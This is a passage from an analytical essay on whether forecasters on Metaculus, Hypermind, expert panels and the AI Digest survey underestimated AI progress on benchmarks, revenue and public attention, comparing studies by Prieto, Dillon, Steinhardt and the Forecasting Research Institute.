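Two years earlier, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, had found weak signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting too much progress. He looked at 41 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that asked whether an AI development would happen by a given date. The Community Prediction implied that about 17 of them would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%. When he used the probabilities of the more sceptical forecasters instead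 (the 25th percentile of the crowd), that chance rose to 25%. Dillon also expected progress on different questions to be correlated, which makes such a shortfall less surprising.

On eight of Prieto's 16 numerical questions, progress was faster or less safe than forecast, and on the other eight it was slower or safer. Only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast, and both were about numbers of papers. He concluded that the crowd was overconfident on numerical questions, in both directions. A few questions about when something would happen had also resolved, mostly earlier than forecast, but he gave this little weight because events that are running late haven't happened yet, so they aren't counted.

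The two studies cover different kinds of questions. A milestone question resolves "no" if nobody attempts the task, or if somebody succeeds without meeting all the question's conditions, and Dillon found examples of both. In one case a system had met the technical requirements, but the question also required submitting the work to a journal, which nobody had done. Prieto's benchmark questions have no such threshold, and any improvement on the record raises the answer. Forecasters could easily overestimate the chance of particular milestones while underestimating the overall rise in test scores.

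The two evaluations also differ in timing. Dillon took each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, and his yes-or-no questions all looked less than a year ahead, with a median of 77 days. Prieto took forecasts when questions closed, and his questions looked up to two years ahead. But shorter horizons can't explain the disagreement, because Prieto's crowd underestimated benchmarks most at the shortest horizons. The type of question seems the likelier reason.

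In its May 2023 analysis, Metaculus said too few questions had resolved since Dillon's study to tell whether his conclusions had changed. Prieto also looked for bias in the smaller series of AI questions from 2019 and 2020 and found none in either direction.

### Would the bias last?

On 1 August 2023 Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked Prieto how much of the benchmark result was a statistical artefact and how much was a real bias that would persist. He also asked for the probability that Metaculus would prove to have underestimated progress again once a similar set of new benchmark questions resolved.

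Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. That is much more cautious than a p-value below 0.01 might suggest, but it seems about right given how much the questions overlap. He thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker, because they had fewer questions and some special circumstances. He didn't estimate how likely the bias was to continue. It might disappear because AI progress slowed, which he wouldn't bet on, or because forecasters had learned to be more bullish. He expected that some already had, and said that he certainly had. A week later, Mühlbacher announced that Metaculus had opened a question on whether the underestimation would continue.

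## Do other studies find that forecasters underestimate AI progress?

Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores too, sometimes by far more than the Metaculus crowd did in Prieto's data. But Metaculus later did well on two prominent benchmarks. Recent forecasters have also badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make, whereas Prieto found that Metaculus slightly overestimated economic indicators.

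This evidence comes from quite different forecasting exercises. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in 2022 and has surveyed a standing panel since 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI, asked its followers to predict AI progress in 2025.

| Exercise | Forecasters | Date of forecasts | Tests of AI ability | How far ahead |
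|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto's data | Metaculus users | December 2020 to April 2021 | 13 benchmarks, mostly vision and language | 4 months to 2 years |
| Steinhardt's forecasts | Hypermind and Metaculus users | 2021 and 2022 | Mainly two, on mathematics and exam questions | About 1 year |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts | June to October 2022 | Three benchmarks and a mathematics contest | About 2 to 3 years |
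| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers, many new to AI work | Around the end of 2024 | Five, mostly coding and computer use | About 1 year |
| Expert panel | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Since mid-2025 | Varies by survey | Months to decades |

Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

### Did Metaculus make the same mistake again?

The most direct test would be a question Metaculus opened in August 2023 in response to Prieto. It measured bias by the average outcome percentile across a set of benchmark questions, so an average well above 50% would mean that forecasters had again underestimated progress. Peter Mühlbacher pointed out that the average could fall below 50% if forecasters overreacted to Prieto's post.

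There seems to be no published result. Even a clear result would not exactly replicate Prieto's evaluation, because the question was about the Community Prediction and Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction. Luck would also affect the result. On 32 independent questions, the number of benchmark questions Prieto had, a perfectly calibrated crowd would average between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Mühlbacher also encouraged people to revise their benchmark forecasts if the new question pointed to a bias, and if enough people did so, their revisions would have helped to remove it.

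A smaller test began in 2021, when Steinhardt paid for Hypermind forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best system solved 50.3%. The best MMLU score was also far higher than they expected.

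The Hypermind forecast for MATH was too low because of a single system, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% right around the deadline. Shortly before that, the forecast would have looked slightly too high.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with those on Metaculus the same day. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but a little more bullish, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasts, made about a month later, did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. One participant recalled that an earlier version of Hypermind's website had limited how wide a forecast could be, which would make extreme misses more likely.

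*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats 2023 as another year in which forecasters underestimated progress. That is true of Hypermind on MMLU, but not of Metaculus. Two results are too few to show that Metaculus had lost its bias. Unlike forecasters in early 2021, its users had also just seen Minerva multiply the MATH record by seven.

### Experts and superforecasters

The most lopsided results come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172. Four of them concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters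 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

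If these are the probabilities of doing at least that well, the average outcome percentile is about 90% for superforecasters and 75% for experts, compared with 63% for the benchmarks in Prieto's data. The gap is due as much to the tests as to the forecasters. Prieto's crowd had no bias on average over two years, partly because records on several old benchmarks stopped improving, while the tournament used tests on which language models were about to improve very quickly. The four outcomes also depend on much the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

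General pessimism about technology can't explain the misses on AI, because the same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

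Some writers have gone further and concluded that AI researchers learn faster than superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says Steinhardt's experiment showed that both groups underestimated progress at first, and that by the second year only the superforecasters still did. The evidence for this was thin. Steinhardt based his impression of experts in the first year on informal conversations, and the main expert forecasts he could check in the second year were two he had made himself.

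He compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023. Metaculus then gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. This only compared forecasts with other forecasts, but the eventual results confirmed that both groups had underestimated progress, the experts by less.

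### Harder baselines than chance

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or experts, beat neither rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

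Prieto's baseline, a flat distribution over the allowed range, is much easier to beat. He did not score the 69 Metaculus forecasts against either of these rules, so his data don't show whether the crowd added anything to what a reader could learn from a chart of past results.

The crowd might have done at least as well as the rules. The tournament's comparison covers all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of those questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. MATH fit neither description, and anyone who had expected no change in its scores before Minerva would have done even worse than Hypermind. In Prieto's data, the long-run trend would have predicted results on the photograph-labelling test PASCAL-Context better than the crowd did, but it would have done worse than the crowd on the number of research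 papers, whose growth slowed.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a stronger case for extrapolating trends. Nardo argues that some people built excellent records forecasting AI capabilities largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their records on politics, the economy and culture are worse. The argument is based on people already known for their success, so it can't show how well the method works for everyone who tries it.

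### Benchmark forecasts since 2024

One would expect the AI Digest survey's respondents to be bullish about AI progress. The organisers recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the survey's organisers, compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

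| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

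Epoch AI concluded that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but a bit generous overall. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. Four of the five results were above the median forecast. The RE-Bench result might also have been higher, since it came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other strong models had not been tested.

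The near-perfect median on FrontierMath is also largely due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates responses from before and after the announcement. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 had already been exceeded by the end of 2024, while later respondents gave much higher figures. The announcement had helped forecasters catch up, as Minerva had on Metaculus.

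On Cybench, some respondents failed to extend the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores had been rising steeply, forecasters predicted too much progress, expecting scores to approach 90% within the year. Epoch AI reports how far the median forecasts missed, but outcome percentiles like Prieto's can't be calculated without each person's range of uncertainty.

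The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides newer evidence. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

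The experts underestimated progress, since their forecast for 2030 came true within weeks. But one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. Luck on a few problems could account for much of the gap between the forecast and the result.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast a different measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and reports the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and superforecasters' was 3.5. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Institute notes in *Experts and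 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median will be too low if the record rises by more than 18 minutes in the almost eight months that remained.

Superforecasters are no longer clearly more cautious than experts. Their median date for a model that can complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Prieto had expected forecasters to become more bullish with experience, and both groups did. Between 2025 and 2026 they raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact on society, and superforecasters raised theirs by more.

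Even forecasters with good records have underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes how, within weeks, Cotra judged the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

### Money and public attention

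The AI Digest respondents made their biggest relative underestimate on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year.)

An outdated starting point explains part of this. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which was far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Some respondents may also have forecast total sales for the year instead of the annualised rate, but of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant the annualised rate and only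 two clearly meant the total.

This result departs from Prieto's pattern, but it uses a different measure. His economic questions were mostly about share prices and the weight of technology companies in share indices, which depend on interest rates and investors' moods as well as on AI. The AI Digest question was about what customers pay three AI companies, which is much closer to the "real world" impact that Prieto suspected was lagging behind benchmarks. By this measure, the impact arrived faster than a very bullish group expected, though this is only one question.

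The result on public attention fits his suspicion better. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse at predicting real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That seems plausible for revenue, where the figures were a few months out of date and missed more than a quarter of the starting total.
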